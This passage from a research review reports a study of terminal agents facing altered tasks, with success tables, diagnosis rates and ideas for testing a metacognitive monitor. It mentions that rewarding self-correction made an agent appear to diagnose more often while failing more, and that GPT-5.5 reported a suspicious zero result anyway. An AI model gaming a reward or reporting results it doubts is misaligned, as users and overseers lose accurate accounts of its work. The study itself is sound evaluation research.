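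3. GPT-5.5 builds the changed environment and writes a solution for it. This new solution must pass, and the original reference solution must fail.
4. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve real adaptation, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks for the evaluation: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each version five times, with up to 32 turns per attempt. The table shows success rates in per cent, before and after the change.

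| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
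| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse after the changes, and success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the changed ones.

In one task, the agent had to start a server, but `nohup`, the usual command for running it in the background, no longer worked. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, started the server without `nohup` and passed. In another, it kept using `nohup` and failed.

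Other changes produced no error message. One task was to count the lines in some log files that contained certain words, but the files now used a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote that the zeros looked suspicious, repeated the search and reported zero anyway. In another task, it built a web service but stopped without launching it, so the error that the change would have caused at startup never appeared. A monitor that responded only to error messages would have missed both failures.

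### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step of the attempts on changed Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed a problem at similar rates, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of attempts. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent and found a way past it in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. Most of the difference between these two agents arose after they had noticed the problem.

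The weaker agents repeated failed methods more often. The last two columns of this table show the pass rate for agents that got past the obstacle, split by whether they had first identified the cause. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attempts that repeated a failed method | Attempts that ended right after a failed or partial step | Passed, cause identified | Passed, cause not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
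| GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 14 | 96 | 68 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1 | 11 | 87 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 21 | 64 | 22 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7 | 16 | 64 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1 | 31 | 57 | 16 |

These figures don't prove that diagnosis causes success, because some problems may be easier both to diagnose and to fix. GPT-5.5 also had access to each attempt's pass or fail result when it labelled the steps, which may have influenced the labels, although its instructions required separate evidence for each one.

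The SAIL-ON results seem to conflict with this, since Holder and colleagues found that describing a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it. But those agents had to place the novelty in a general classification, with types such as "objects" or "interactions", whereas a terminal agent's diagnosis had to be specific enough to guide a response, such as finding that `nohup` was blocking the server. Knowing that the door is locked would help the delivery robot much more than knowing that its "interaction" with the door has changed.

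### Whether a monitor would have helped

Singh and colleagues tested agents when the instruction stated exactly what had changed but not how to respond. On Endless Terminals, this recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost success (59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models), so a perfect diagnosis could be very valuable. They did not test an agent with a separate monitor. A real monitor that only reported problems would probably achieve less, because it would sometimes be wrong and the agent would already have used some of its turns. A monitor that also suggested a remedy might achieve more.

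More computation at the object level also helped some models. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7 per cent, and fell to 70.8 per cent at high effort. Adding a monitor to GPT-5.4-mini at low effort might therefore show a large gain that higher effort would have produced without the monitor.

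Singh and colleagues tested a prompt that made the agent label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which was the closest thing to a meta-level in their study. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model they had already trained on both original and changed tasks. Without further training, the prompt raised success on new changed tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent. A version trained with the prompt from the start reached 37.9 per cent.

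However, the same model chose both the labels and the commands, so nothing independent checked its reasoning. The prompt also included advice on when to use each label, which may have helped more than the labelling itself.

The researchers then rewarded some versions of the model for particular behaviours during training. One reward encouraged the agent to try new fixes after diagnosing a failure. With this reward, the agent appeared to correct itself far more often but performed worse. Within two commands of a failure, it took a step labelled as diagnosis or revision 88.2 per cent of the time, up from 31.5 per cent. But 41.2 per cent of its commands failed, up from 17.0 per cent, and its success rate on the changed tasks dropped to 25.1 per cent.

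The study has other limits. GPT-5.5 helped to create the tests, judged the attempts and took the tests itself. The study also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once, which probably favours that model. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning, so the results don't compare them on equal terms. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may adapt better.

Every task also had a solution, so an agent could gain nothing by recognising that a task was impossible. Upreti and colleagues propose including unsolvable tasks in tests of metacognitive monitoring.

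The task pairs would suit the missing experiment. A designer could test four versions of the same agent: alone, with a monitor, with the same extra computing but no monitor, and with interruptions at random steps. If random interruptions helped as much as the monitor's, its trigger would add nothing. Each version should also attempt the original tasks, where false alarms can only do harm. Suppose the monitor raised success by 10 points on changed tasks but lowered it by 1 point on unchanged ones. It would raise overall success only if more than one task in 11 involved a change.
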